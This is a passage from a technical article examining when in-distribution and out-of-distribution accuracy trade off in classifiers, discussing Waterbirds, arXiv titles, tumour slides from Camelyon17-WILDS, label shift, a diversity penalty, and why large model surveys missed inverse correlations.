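
They did this for two kinds of model. The first was a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the outputs of a pretrained ResNet-50 whose weights stay fixed. The second was a fine-tuned ResNet-50, in which training also changes the network's weights. The ranges below are approximate readings from the axes of their plots.

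| Model | ID accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 87% to 97% | 52% to 88% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 77% to 95% | 67% to 85% |

Teney and colleagues report an inverse correlation for both kinds of model. The linear probes all receive the same image features, so weighting fixed features differently is enough to produce it. Ordinary training methods were also enough, without the method for deliberately training a diverse set of models that they added in their experiment on tumour slides from several hospitals.

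An earlier version of their paper reports the trade-off both within and across methods. Across methods, the one with the best ID accuracy is not the one with the best OOD accuracy. This is unsurprising on Waterbirds, since resampling the groups removes the link between bird and background that raises ID accuracy. The trade-off within a method matters more to someone who has already chosen one, because the epoch with the best ID accuracy can be the wrong one to keep. The earlier version concludes that ID validation is poorly suited to deciding when to stop training and to choosing a model.

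The paper shows these results as scatter plots, without a slope or correlation coefficient for either kind of model. The pattern doesn't have to hold within each method. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, longer ERM training improved both measures, so a plot of those ERM checkpoints alone would slope upwards.

### Sorting papers by title

The second dataset, WildTime-arXiv, contains papers from arXiv, a public archive where researchers post their papers. It is part of *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a collection of datasets for studying how models perform as data changes over time. The task is to predict which of 172 subject categories a paper belongs to. Teney and colleagues describe the input as the paper's abstract, but Yao and colleagues say it is only the title.

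The ID data are titles of papers from 2007 to 2016, with about 1.02 million for training and 113,000 for testing. The OOD data are about 927,000 titles from 2017 to 2022. Yao and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, with ERM. Its accuracy was 53.8% on the ID test titles and 45.9% on the OOD titles.

They explain the drop with the example of the phrase "neural network attack", which was at first popular in computer security but gradually became more common in machine learning. The phrase is a spurious feature, because a model that learned from the older papers to associate it with security would misclassify many of the newer ones.

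Teney and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-tiny, a very small language model, with ERM, resampling to make the classes equally common, ordinary mixup and selective mixup. They also tried adjusting a trained model's outputs for a change in class frequencies. As with the bird photographs, they used ten seeds and plotted every epoch. The plot covers ID accuracies of about 44% to 54% and OOD accuracies of about 39% to 49%. They report a clear trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy across methods, and across seeds and epochs within a method.

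### Changed words or changed class frequencies?

A trade-off between older and newer papers does not require any word to change its meaning. It can also arise because some categories grow faster than others, a change known as label shift. For the phrase "neural network attack", Bayes' rule separates the two effects:

$$\frac{P(\text{ML} \mid \text{phrase})}{P(\text{security} \mid \text{phrase})} = \frac{P(\text{ML})}{P(\text{security})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{phrase} \mid \text{ML})}{P(\text{phrase} \mid \text{security})}.$$

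The left side gives the odds that a paper with this phrase belongs to machine learning rather than security. The first ratio on the right compares the sizes of the two categories, and the second compares how often each uses the phrase. The odds can rise because machine learning has more papers overall or because a larger share of its papers are about attacks, and only the second change concerns the text.

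Class frequencies alone can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose there are two categories, A and B, and 20% of the titles in each fit either one equally well. Two models both classify the other 80% correctly, but one assigns every ambiguous title to A and the other assigns them all to B. Category A makes up 70% of papers in the earlier period and 40% in the later one.

| Choice for ambiguous titles | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
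|---|---|---|
| Category A | 94% | 88% |
| Category B | 86% | 92% |

The ranking reverses although each category produces the same kinds of titles as before.

There is good evidence that label shift accounts for part of the result on the real titles. It comes from a later study, *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, in which Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024) noticed that choosing pairs by a rule also changes how often each class appears in training. If there are two classes and every pair must contain one example of each, each class supplies half of the training examples, whatever its share of the original data. With more classes, such pairing still makes the class frequencies more even.

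To separate this side effect from the mixing itself, they trained models on the same selected pairs without averaging them. On the arXiv titles, these models still had higher OOD accuracy than ERM. They then measured how far the class frequencies in training were from those in the later papers. OOD accuracy rose roughly linearly as the two got closer, in every test period. A model trained with the actual class frequencies of the test data, which gave it an unfair advantage, also lay close to the line. They concluded that the methods were mostly correcting for label shift.

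The arXiv categories became more evenly sized over time, but the later papers were still closer to the old class frequencies than to an even split. This explains why making all 172 classes equally common went too far and gave very poor OOD accuracy. Drawing equally from each time period changed the class frequencies less and worked much better.

Training that moves the class frequencies towards those of later papers tends to lower ID accuracy, because it moves them away from those of earlier papers. Adjusting a model's outputs for label shift is designed to trade ID accuracy for OOD accuracy in this way, so including such methods accounts for some of the downward slope in the arXiv plot.

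Class frequencies do not explain everything, however. The first version of the selective mixup study (2023) also reports ID accuracy. On the arXiv titles, models trained on the selected pairs without mixing were much more accurate ID, and less accurate OOD, than models trained on the same kinds of pairs with mixing, even though both groups were trained with the same class frequencies. The comparison does not show whether the models trained with mixing relied less on outdated phrases or differed in some other way.

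The cause of the trade-off within a single training run is harder to identify. The class frequencies in the training data stay the same across epochs, but the model's tendency to favour common categories can change as it learns. One could check this by correcting the outputs for the later class frequencies at every epoch and plotting the results again. If the downward slope disappeared, label shift would be the likely cause, but if it remained, changes in the text would be more plausible.

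Two other datasets bear on the role of class frequencies. One contains hospital records, which the models use to predict whether a patient will be readmitted within 15 days. The larger class makes up 78% of the training records but only 67% of the later ones. Teney and colleagues scored the models by how well they ranked readmitted patients above others. ID and OOD scores mostly rose together, and balancing the classes in training improved both. A model can't raise its score on this measure by favouring the more common class, so a trade-off caused only by class frequencies should disappear, as it did. But the records differ from the arXiv titles in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the titles.

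The other dataset contains American school portraits from 1930 onwards, labelled male or female. Its classes become more balanced over time. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad swapped the training and test periods, so that models trained on the newer portraits and were tested on the older, less balanced ones. Methods that had improved OOD accuracy before the swap now reduced it, as their explanation predicted. The swap also reversed every other change between the periods, including those in hairstyle and dress, so it doesn't completely isolate the effect of class frequencies.

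On Waterbirds, the same study's results instead support the view that the background causes most of the trade-off. Landbirds are 77% of the training images, so class frequencies could also matter, but when landbirds and waterbirds are drawn equally often, about 95% of the backgrounds still match the bird. The most successful form of selective mixup paired landbirds with waterbirds on the same background. This makes the two equally common on each background, so the background no longer predicts the label. The method did about as well as, but no better than, resampling all four groups equally, which also removes the link between bird and background.

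The right remedy depends on the cause. For pure label shift, a developer can leave the model unchanged and multiply each predicted class probability by the ratio of the new class frequency to the old one. In the two-category example, an ambiguous title has a 70% predicted probability of belonging to A and 30% of belonging to B. The correction changes these to 40% and 60%, so the prediction switches to B, the better choice. Correcting for class frequencies would do little for a model that mistakes a gull in a forest for a landbird, because the model would still treat the forest as evidence of a landbird.

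## Tumour slides from an unseen hospital

Camelyon17-WILDS is a collection of tissue images from five hospitals. Teney and colleagues made it their main example of an inverse correlation and trained about 25,000 small classifiers on it. Unlike Waterbirds, it has no planted misleading background, and unlike with the arXiv titles, none of the trade-off comes from changing class frequencies.

### Five hospitals

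Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built the dataset as part of *WILDS*, a collection of distribution shifts that arise in practice. They started from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, on which pathologists had outlined the areas containing breast cancer. They cut the slides into 96-by-96-pixel patches. A model has to decide whether the central 32 by 32 pixels of a patch contain any tumour.

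| Set | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three | 30 | 302,436 |
| ID validation | The same three | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| OOD validation | A fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| OOD test | A fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

Laboratories stain tissue with dyes to make its structure visible, and both the resulting colours and the scanners differ between hospitals. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) lists 3DHistech scanners at hospitals 0, 1 and 3, and Philips and Hamamatsu scanners at hospitals 2 and 4. Hospital 2 is the test hospital (*Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, 2026), so its make of scanner appears only in the test data.

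The shift counts as natural because these differences come from the hospitals' ordinary work rather than from edits to the images. But it is not a typical change of hospital, because Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital whose patches looked the most distinctive.

They trained DenseNet-121, a deep image network, from scratch with ERM and three other methods, using ten random seeds for each. One of the three, CORAL, makes the network's internal features have similar means and covariances at every training hospital. The table gives average accuracies, with standard deviations across seeds in brackets.

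| Source of the patches | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals (ID validation) | 93.2% (5.2) | 93.7% (5.2) | 91.6% (7.7) | 95.4% (3.6) |
| Validation hospital | 84.9% (3.1) | 85.5% (2.2) | 86.2% (1.4) | 86.2% (1.4) |
| Test hospital | 70.3% (6.4) | 68.4% (7.3) | 64.2% (8.1) | 59.5% (7.7) |

CORAL has the highest ID accuracy and the lowest accuracy at the test hospital. But its ID lead over ERM is only about as large as the standard error of the difference, and IRM is below ERM on both measures, so the results for the four methods are weak evidence of an inverse correlation.

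The low test accuracy does not mean that the test hospital's patches are harder to classify. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set, ERM's accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained the same type of network, chose the checkpoint on ID data, and still found a gap. Accuracy was 96.6% on the ID validation patches, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two unseen hospitals.

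### What could mislead a model here

Koh and colleagues selected equal numbers of tumour and normal patches from each hospital in Camelyon17-WILDS, so the hospital's colour scheme, the obvious candidate for a spurious feature, gives no information about the label. The balancing also rules out label shift. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) nonetheless describes the dataset as one in which the hospital is correlated with the label. Colour does predict whether an image contains cancer in the two-hospital version of Camelyon17 used in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026).

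The exact shade of each slide may remain as a subtler cue, because the classes were balanced within each hospital but not within each slide. Nearly all the tumour patches were kept, and normal patches were drawn at random until the hospital's totals matched. A slide with a large tumour can supply mostly tumour patches, and a slide with a small one mostly normal patches. A model that recognises a slide by its shade can then guess the label from the slide's more common class. This would help on the ID validation patches, which come from the same slides, but could mislead the model at another hospital. A colour difference between tumour and normal tissue could also depend on how a particular laboratory stains its slides.

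Teney and colleagues do not identify the cue behind their result. They suggest that interpretability methods could show whether models with different ID and OOD accuracies rely on different features.

### Retraining the last layer

Miller and colleagues had already found that models with 95% ID accuracy could score almost anything at the test hospital. This wide scatter remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs. Teney and colleagues looked for a pattern inside the scatter by holding most of the network fixed:

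1. They took the ten DenseNet-121 networks that Koh and colleagues had trained on the three training hospitals with different seeds.
2. They froze every layer except the last, so that each network always turned a given patch into the same list of features.
3. They replaced the last layer, a linear classifier, with a randomly initialized one and trained it with ERM for one to ten epochs.
4. They repeated this with ten new seeds for each network.

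Combining ten networks, ten seeds and ten training lengths gave 1,000 ERM models. A second round of retraining used a method that trains 24 classifiers side by side and pushes them to differ, which gave another 24,000 models.

### The diversity penalty

The method comes from Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*. They started from the observation that a new random seed often changes very little about what a network learns. They made images from four blocks, each taken from a different dataset and sufficient to predict the label. They trained 32 ordinary models in each of five repetitions. Every model relied on the handwritten-digit block and did no better than chance when only another block was informative.

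To obtain models that use other features, the method adds a penalty to the usual classification loss. For the tumour slides, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + 10 \sum_{x} \sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j(h), \qquad h = f(x).$$

Here $f$ is the frozen network, $h$ is its list of features for training patch $x$, and $g_i(h)$ is the score that classifier $i$ gives its top-ranked class. The gradient $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ gives the rate at which this score changes with each feature. The inner sum covers all 276 pairs of the 24 classifiers.

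If two classifiers respond to the same features in the same way, their gradients point in the same direction and the dot product is large and positive. For example, with only two features, two classifiers that both use the first have gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, with a dot product of 1. If one switches to the second feature, the dot product falls to 0. The classification loss penalizes wrong labels on the training patches, so the easiest way to reduce the total loss is for the classifiers to use different features that all predict the label. Classifiers that agree on the training patches can then disagree on patches from elsewhere.

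The score of a linear classifier is a weighted sum of the features, so its gradient is simply the list of weights for the class it predicts. If $v_i$ stands for that list, the penalty for one patch can be rewritten as

$$\sum_{i<j} v_i \cdot v_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\Big\lVert \sum_i v_i \Big\rVert^2 - \sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2\right).$$

The penalty is therefore lowest when the weights are large but cancel out across the 24 classifiers. In the two-feature example, gradients of $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ give a dot product of $-1$, compared with $0$ for separate features, so the penalty is lower when classifiers use the same feature in opposite directions. Only the classification loss counteracts this, and with a penalty weight as high as 10, some classifiers can end up with poor accuracy even on ID data. Teney and colleagues partly intended this, since they chose the weight and the number of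 classifiers to produce a wide range of ID accuracies.

### A rise, a peak and a decline

For each frozen network, they plotted accuracy at the test hospital against ID validation accuracy. Among the ERM models of a single network, the seed of the last layer made little difference, and the number of epochs mattered more. In nearly every network, the models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

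The effect is small. The close-up plots of the ERM models use the validation hospital instead of the test hospital, and each axis covers only about two percentage points. For eight of the ten networks, the ID axis runs from 96% to 98%.

The classifiers trained with the diversity penalty spread much further, over an ID accuracy axis from 70% to 100%. At the lower end, ID and OOD accuracy rise together. OOD accuracy then peaks and declines as ID accuracy continues to rise, and the ERM models lie along this decline. Teney and colleagues interpret the peak as the point after which a model overfits to the ID data. The shape resembles the regression example with the noisy spurious feature, where some use of the feature improved both ID and OOD performance, but more use improved only ID performance.

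The pattern is uneven across the ten networks and hard to see in some. The paper attributes the unclear cases to regions of the plot that contain few models even with the penalty. OOD accuracy also differs a great deal between networks, as the OOD axes of the ten plots show.

| Range of the OOD axis | Number of networks |
|---|---|
| 45% to 70% | 2 |
| 55% to 80% | 6 |
| 60% to 85% | 1 |
| 65% to 90% | 1 |

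These networks differ only in their original training seed and have similar ID accuracies. A developer would gain far more OOD accuracy by starting from the right network than by stopping retraining at the right epoch. The differences between networks can also hide the decline within each one. Teney and colleagues no longer saw the decline when they pooled all ten networks and kept only the ERM models trained for ten epochs.

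### How far the evidence goes

A two-point change in accuracy at the validation hospital is about 700 patches. Chance could not explain a difference that large if the patches were independent, but they come from only ten slides and neighbouring patches overlap. Miller and colleagues tested the effect of such similarity by building CIFAR-10 sets from altered copies of a few images. OOD accuracy varied much more between models when the test set had few distinct images than when the training set had few. The decline might therefore look different on ten other slides from the same hospital. The 1,000 ERM models are also weaker evidence than 1,000 independent models would be, because they share ten sets of features. The decline recurs in nearly all ten sets, which is the best evidence for it.

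The ID measure also has a weakness, because validation patches come from the same slides as training patches. Koh and colleagues cut patches at steps of 32 pixels, so adjacent patches share two-thirds of their area, and a validation patch can lie right next to a training patch. Part of the gain in ID accuracy over the epochs may therefore come from fitting these 30 slides more closely, which would not help on a new patient's slide, even from the same hospital. Koh and colleagues provided no ID test set because a developer would rarely have labels for only some of a slide's patches. Measuring ID accuracy on held-out whole slides from the training hospitals would show how much of the trade-off remains.

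Another limitation is that only the last layer varies. This layer can reweight the features but cannot create or remove any, and the frozen networks had already learned their features from the same training patches. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had applied the diversity method to whole deep networks, because of the computation it requires, and propose doing so as a further test.

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, by Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, provides some independent evidence from ordinary training of the whole network. It splits a DenseNet-121's error at the unseen hospitals into parts and tracks them through training. One part is the error that would remain if a new linear classifier were trained on the network's features using the unseen hospital's own labels. This measures how well the features separate tumour from normal tissue there. In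 the first epochs this part was fairly stable, and most of the error at the test hospital came from the last layer, since better weights for the same features would have worked at all the hospitals. Later in training, the features became worse at separating the test hospital's tumour patches from its normal ones.

This is consistent with the claim that longer training can do harm, and it traces some of the harm to layers that the frozen-network experiment could not change. Galstyan and colleagues did not correlate ID with OOD accuracy, so this is not a replication. They also found almost no correlation between accuracy at the validation hospital and at the test hospital, so a small decline in the close-up plots for one hospital is weak evidence about accuracy at the other.

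Another doubt concerns the diversity penalty, because ordinary training would not produce most of the 24,000 extra classifiers. A developer choosing among ERM models would see only the narrow right-hand edge of the plot. Teney and colleagues answer that the extra models show a pattern the ERM models already follow, and that a single type of network can have settings for which ID and OOD accuracy do not rise together. These results refute the view that the two always rise together, but they do not establish how much OOD accuracy is lost in normal use. Teney and colleagues also say it is difficult to estimate how often such cases occur.

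### The trade-off is not a law of the task

Teney and colleagues also note that the best methods for this dataset beat both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in their experiment. These methods add knowledge about the task that is not in the training labels. A developer working with stained tissue can randomly change the colours of the training images, so that the exact shade is no longer a useful cue, or convert all images to a standard colouring. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which such colour changes closed the gap between hospitals on a similar dataset made from the same slides. Miller and colleagues found that strong augmentation (random alterations of the training images) greatly reduced the scatter in OOD accuracy but did not remove it.

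Better features can also help. Galstyan and colleagues took a network that had learned from ordinary photographs without labels, froze it, and trained only a linear classifier on the tumour patches. The classifier's error at the test hospital was 7.0%, compared with 28.7% for a DenseNet-121 trained from scratch. Its 93% accuracy is higher than the OOD axis reaches in any of the ten plots by Teney and colleagues, although the classifier, like theirs, was linear and trained with ERM. The decline they found therefore depends on the features their networks had learned.

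In some more recent comparisons, ID and OOD performance move together. In *Shortcut Invariance*, a method that makes classifiers less sensitive to suspected shortcuts reached 95.4% ID and 83.3% OOD accuracy, 1.6 points above ERM's OOD accuracy. A rival method reached 82.6% ID and 74.5% OOD. The two methods differ by almost 13 points in ID accuracy, much more than the range over which the ERM models' OOD accuracy declined, so this comparison fits the rising part of the curve and gives little evidence about the part near the top.

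*PRISM* (2026) tested eight pretrained image models on all 20 pairings of a Camelyon17 training hospital with a different test hospital. It measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random tumour patch higher than a random normal one. With all the training labels, average AUROC at the unseen hospital ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general model of images and text, to 0.996 for Virchow2, which was pretrained on pathology images. Adding labels from the training hospital made the confidence of four of the pathology models more accurate at the test hospital in nearly every pairing.

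An AUROC of 0.996 leaves little room for a trade-off on this task but does not guarantee reliability on other tasks. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* examined 20 large pretrained pathology models and found robustness deficits in all of them, some serious enough to cause major diagnostic errors.

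## Why large surveys of models found no inverse correlation

Wenzel and colleagues tested models on the same tumour slides as part of a survey of more than 31,000 networks, and found no inverse correlation there or on any other dataset. Teney and colleagues, who set out to find counterexamples, did find inverse correlations. Both results can be correct because the correlation depends on which models are tested, and the two groups assembled very different sets of models.

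### What the survey measured

Wenzel and colleagues grouped 36 image datasets into ten tasks. The datasets within a task share the same labels but differ in style, place or source. They fine-tuned nine network architectures pretrained on ImageNet, including ResNet-50, DenseNet and several vision transformers, each on one dataset. They measured ID accuracy on held-out images from that dataset and OOD accuracy on the other data in the task. This gave 172 pairs of ID and OOD data.

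They also varied the learning rate, the number of epochs, the augmentation, the amount of training data, and whether fine-tuning changed the whole network or only its last layer. Their scatter plots include only fully fine-tuned networks that used all the training data, so each plot shows at most 108 networks.

They described four patterns in these plots. Teney and colleagues added inverse correlation as a fifth and ordered all five by the severity of the shift, though they call this ordering "rather informal".

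| Pattern | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy | Example | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Both increase together | ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | Mild |
| Vertical line | Similar ID accuracy, very different OOD accuracy | PACS, sketches to photographs | Larger |
| No clear trend | Both vary, with little connection | Terra Incognita, one camera location to another | Larger |
| Falling line | OOD accuracy drops as ID accuracy rises | Camelyon17-WILDS | Severe |
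| Flat line | OOD accuracy is very low whatever the ID accuracy | DomainNet, infographics to quick drawings | Extreme |

Wenzel and colleagues "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness" and concluded that maximizing ID accuracy is still a good way to maximize OOD accuracy. They allowed that trade-offs may exist, but suspected that these are uncommon unless someone deliberately chooses a test set on which models fail.

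The survey also does not show that OOD accuracy always rises with ID accuracy. The rank correlation between ID and OOD error, which compares only the order of the models, averaged about 0.49. Wenzel and colleagues published averages like this one instead of a coefficient for each of the 172 dataset pairs, so their statement about falling lines is based on the plots.

The number of pairs also overstates the variety of shifts. One task, SVIRO, contains simulated images of the interiors of ten car models. Pairing each car with the nine others gives 90 of the 172 pairs, and nearly all of those 90 show a vertical line. The remaining 82 pairs come from nine other tasks.

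The ordering by severity has a weakness too, because it depends on what "severe" means. If it means the size of the drop in accuracy, the survey's figures contradict the ordering. Average accuracy fell by 35 to 40 percentage points on DomainNet, where almost all pairs show a rising line, but by only 11 to 17 points on Camelyon17-WILDS. The ordering makes more sense if severity means how many useful features become misleading. Teney and colleagues suggest refining the ordering with two measures, one for features that are new after the shift and one for features whose relation to the label changes.

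The pattern also depends on factors other than the distribution shift. Wenzel and colleagues plotted a vertical line for Camelyon17-WILDS, while Teney and colleagues found downward-sloping lines on the same dataset.

### Mixing strong and weak models

As with the coloured digits, differences in general skill push ID and OOD accuracy in the same direction, so they can hide a trade-off. A simple calculation shows how large they have to be. Let $s$ be a model's accuracy without the spurious feature, and let $r$ be its reliance on that feature. Suppose that

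$$\text{ID} = s + a\,r, \qquad \text{OOD} = s - b\,r,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive. If skill and reliance are independent across the population, the terms that combine them have an average of zero, and the covariance is

$$\text{Cov}(\text{ID}, \text{OOD}) = \text{Var}(s) - ab\,\text{Var}(r).$$

Differences in skill push the correlation up, and differences in reliance push it down. To get the correlation itself, divide the covariance by the two standard deviations:

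$$\text{Corr}(\text{ID}, \text{OOD}) = \frac{\text{Var}(s) - ab\,\text{Var}(r)}{\sqrt{\left(\text{Var}(s) + a^2\,\text{Var}(r)\right)\left(\text{Var}(s) + b^2\,\text{Var}(r)\right)}}.$$

The table uses the gain and loss from following colour in Colored MNIST, $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.65$, and sets the standard deviation of reliance to 0.3. The spreads are invented for illustration.

| Standard deviation of skill | Correlation between ID and OOD accuracy |
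|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.02 | −0.77 |
| 0.05 | −0.29 |
| 0.10 | +0.18 |
| 0.15 | +0.44 |

The trade-off is equally strong in every row. If two models have the same skill, the one that relies more on the spurious feature is always better ID and worse OOD. Yet the correlation changes from strongly negative to moderately positive as the population becomes more mixed in skill. The sign flips when the standard deviation of skill exceeds $\sqrt{ab}$ times that of reliance, a threshold of about 7.6 percentage points here.

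If skill and reliance are also related, the covariance has an extra term, $(a - b)\,\text{Cov}(s, r)$. Since $b$ is larger than $a$ in this example, the correlation becomes more positive if skilled models rely less on the spurious feature, and more negative if they rely on it more.

In the survey's results for Camelyon17-WILDS, architectures with higher ID accuracy tend to have higher OOD accuracy, although other comparisons on this dataset show the opposite trend. Wenzel and colleagues list the average error of each architecture, with hyperparameters chosen by ID validation. The Swin transformer had an error of 2.6% ID and 13.7% OOD, while gMLP had 4.1% and 21.4%. Across all nine architectures, the correlation between ID and OOD error is about +0.87. The OOD averages have standard errors of 1.5 to 4.5 points, so the exact correlation is uncertain, but it is clearly not negative.

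This does not prove that a decline exists within each architecture, because Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks pretrained on ImageNet, whereas Teney and colleagues retrained the last layer of networks trained only on tumour slides. But a positive correlation between architectures cannot rule out a decline within one of them.

Wenzel and colleagues warned against pooling results from different dataset pairs. Some pairs are easier than others both ID and OOD, so pooling them can make ID and OOD accuracy appear to rise together. They therefore calculated each correlation within a single pair. But within each pair they pooled all architectures, augmentations and fine-tuning methods, which can have the same effect if some networks are better than others on both ID and OOD data.

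### Keeping one checkpoint from each run

Researchers can see a trade-off that develops during training only if they keep checkpoints from different stages. If they keep only the last checkpoint of each run, or the one with the best ID accuracy, most of the models have similar ID accuracy, and the plot shows only a narrow part of the full relationship.

Teney and colleagues demonstrated this with their own tumour classifiers. They excluded the classifiers trained with the diversity penalty and plotted only the ERM classifiers trained for ten epochs, with all ten frozen networks on one plot. The falling lines disappeared, and the points formed a vertical line like the one in the survey.

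The plot makes two changes by fixing the number of epochs and pooling the networks. Fixing the epochs removes most of the variation within each network, because the ten seeds for the last layer made little difference. Each network contributes a small cluster of ten points. The clusters have similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy, so together they form a vertical line.

Pooling would have obscured the decline even if all the epochs had stayed in the plot. In the calculation above, skill raised ID and OOD accuracy equally, which can turn a negative correlation positive. The original training seeds of the tumour networks mainly changed OOD accuracy, so pooling them weakens the correlation without reversing it. Suppose that the decline within each network is perfectly straight and gives OOD accuracy a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while differences between networks add an independent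 standard deviation of 5 points. The pooled correlation is then

$$-\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 5^2}} \approx -0.10.$$

A decline that is perfectly regular within every network would look like random scatter.

The survey gave little opportunity to see changes during training. Wenzel and colleagues first tried 3, 10, 100 and 1,000 epochs on three datasets. For the main experiment they kept 10 and 100, as part of a small set of options that included the best-performing models. Each plot therefore has at most two training lengths for any given architecture, augmentation and learning rate, which is too few to show OOD accuracy rising and then declining.

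They also advised readers to focus on the densest regions of the plots, because networks elsewhere had usually not finished learning. This is a sensible way to ignore failed runs, but it also draws attention away from models with lower ID accuracy, some of which might have higher OOD accuracy.

Plotting checkpoints from throughout training can reveal a trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, if one exists. Miller and colleagues followed networks through 350 epochs on CIFAR-10 and still found that out-of-distribution accuracy rose with in-distribution accuracy.

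### Two disputed studies

Teney and colleagues made the same objection to *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with planted spurious features. It contains about 152,000 computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In one version, each breed has its own background in 97% of the images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images share a single background across all breeds. At test time, each breed appears against a background that was paired with a different breed in training.

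This makes the background highly misleading. If the two training environments are equally large, a model that used only the background, guessing when it saw the shared one, would correctly classify about 94% of ID images and none of the test images.

Lynch and colleagues compared six training methods on six versions of the benchmark. With a ResNet-18, the methods' average OOD accuracies ranged from 60.6% to 71.9%, while all six reached 98% to 99% ID. Lynch and colleagues reported no correlation between ID and OOD performance and contrasted this with the findings of Teney and colleagues.

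Teney and colleagues answered that the statement is correct but misleading, because choosing models for maximum ID accuracy made any other result impossible to observe. The description of the experiments in *Spawrious* supports this criticism. Lynch and colleagues tuned hyperparameters and selected models by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, and they left the individual ID accuracies out of their results table to save space. Six methods whose ID accuracies lie within about one point of each other provide almost no information about a correlation in either direction.

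The criticism shows that the result is uninformative, but not that the selection hid an inverse correlation. A model that relies only on the background reaches 94% ID accuracy. To reach 98% or 99%, a model has to recognize at least some of the dogs, which should also help on the OOD test images. OOD accuracy could therefore rise with ID accuracy over part of the range. Recording both accuracies at every epoch would settle the question.

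The other dispute concerns *Back-to-Bones* (Angarano, Martini and colleagues, 2022), a study of domain generalization, which means training a model to work in domains it has not seen. The study compared methods designed for this purpose with better backbones, the pretrained networks on which researchers build a classifier. ERM with a strong backbone and good augmentation outperformed recent domain generalization methods. Angarano and colleagues concluded that strong backbones leave little room for such methods to improve on ERM.

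According to Teney and colleagues, this study also trained every model for a large, fixed number of epochs and kept only the models with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. It therefore could not detect a method whose benefit requires giving up some ID accuracy. They add that researchers who assume that ID and OOD accuracy rise together, and so discard models with lower ID accuracy, can no longer test that assumption.

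On the bird photographs, the group DRO model trained for 300 epochs had higher ID accuracy than the one trained for one epoch, but its worst-group accuracy was about 9 points lower. Using a long fixed schedule or selecting by ID validation would therefore lead to reporting the 300-epoch model and understating the worst-group accuracy that group DRO can achieve. Without results from the discarded checkpoints, we cannot tell whether *Back-to-Bones* understates any method in this way.

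The selection rule had empirical support. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found that choosing models on held-out data from the training domains worked better than holding out one whole training domain at a time, across multiple datasets and methods. But they cautioned that this did not make it the right way to tune hyperparameters. No method beat ERM's average performance by more than one point under any selection rule they tried.

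### Different architectures, similar reliance

Surveys often include many architectures to vary how the models behave, but Teney and colleagues argue that this is not enough because different designs can share the same biases. Convolutional networks and vision transformers, for example, fail in similar ways. Most networks also learn by gradient descent, and many learn simple features more readily than complex ones.

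In the calculation above, this means that reliance on the spurious feature varies little between models. If its standard deviation falls from 0.3 to 0.03 while that of skill stays at 0.02, the correlation changes from −0.77 to about +0.60. Relying on the spurious feature still lowers out-of-distribution accuracy by as much as before, but all the models rely on it to nearly the same extent, so differences in skill determine the slope.

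But shared biases cannot explain all of the survey's results, because its networks often differed greatly in OOD accuracy. In the pairs with a vertical line, Wenzel and colleagues found that the models' ranking by OOD accuracy was largely random from one pair to the next. They also ran a factor analysis, which identifies a few underlying quantities that explain many measurements. One factor accounted for most of the variation in ID accuracy, and a separate factor appeared almost only in OOD measurements. The networks therefore varied in ways that affected OOD accuracy without changing ID accuracy much. This variation produces vertical scatter, which can hide a small decline in OOD accuracy.

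### Which models matter in practice?

Someone who needs an image classifier usually chooses among well-tuned models, and Wenzel and colleagues designed their survey to reflect this. A developer would not consider a tumour classifier with 75% ID accuracy when ordinary training gives 96%. If a trade-off appeared only among such models, it would have little effect on which model people choose in practice.

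This defence is convincing for the choice of a pretrained network. The table gives the survey's average errors over all ten tasks, with the augmentation chosen by ID validation.

| Architecture | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 10.1% | 36.4% |
| Swin | 11.1% | 37.1% |
| ViT-B | 12.4% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.4% | 40.6% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 12.9% | 40.7% |
| ResMLP | 13.4% | 41.3% |
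| gMLP | 14.0% | 41.3% |
| MLP-Mixer | 14.2% | 42.5% |
| DenseNet-169 | 14.5% | 44.3% |

Apart from ties, the order is the same in both columns. A developer who picked the network with the lowest average ID error would also get the one with the lowest average OOD error. Wenzel and colleagues caution that the networks differed in their pretraining, so the ranking may not reflect their architectures, though this matters less to someone choosing among networks that are already trained. The averages also do not show the order on individual datasets.

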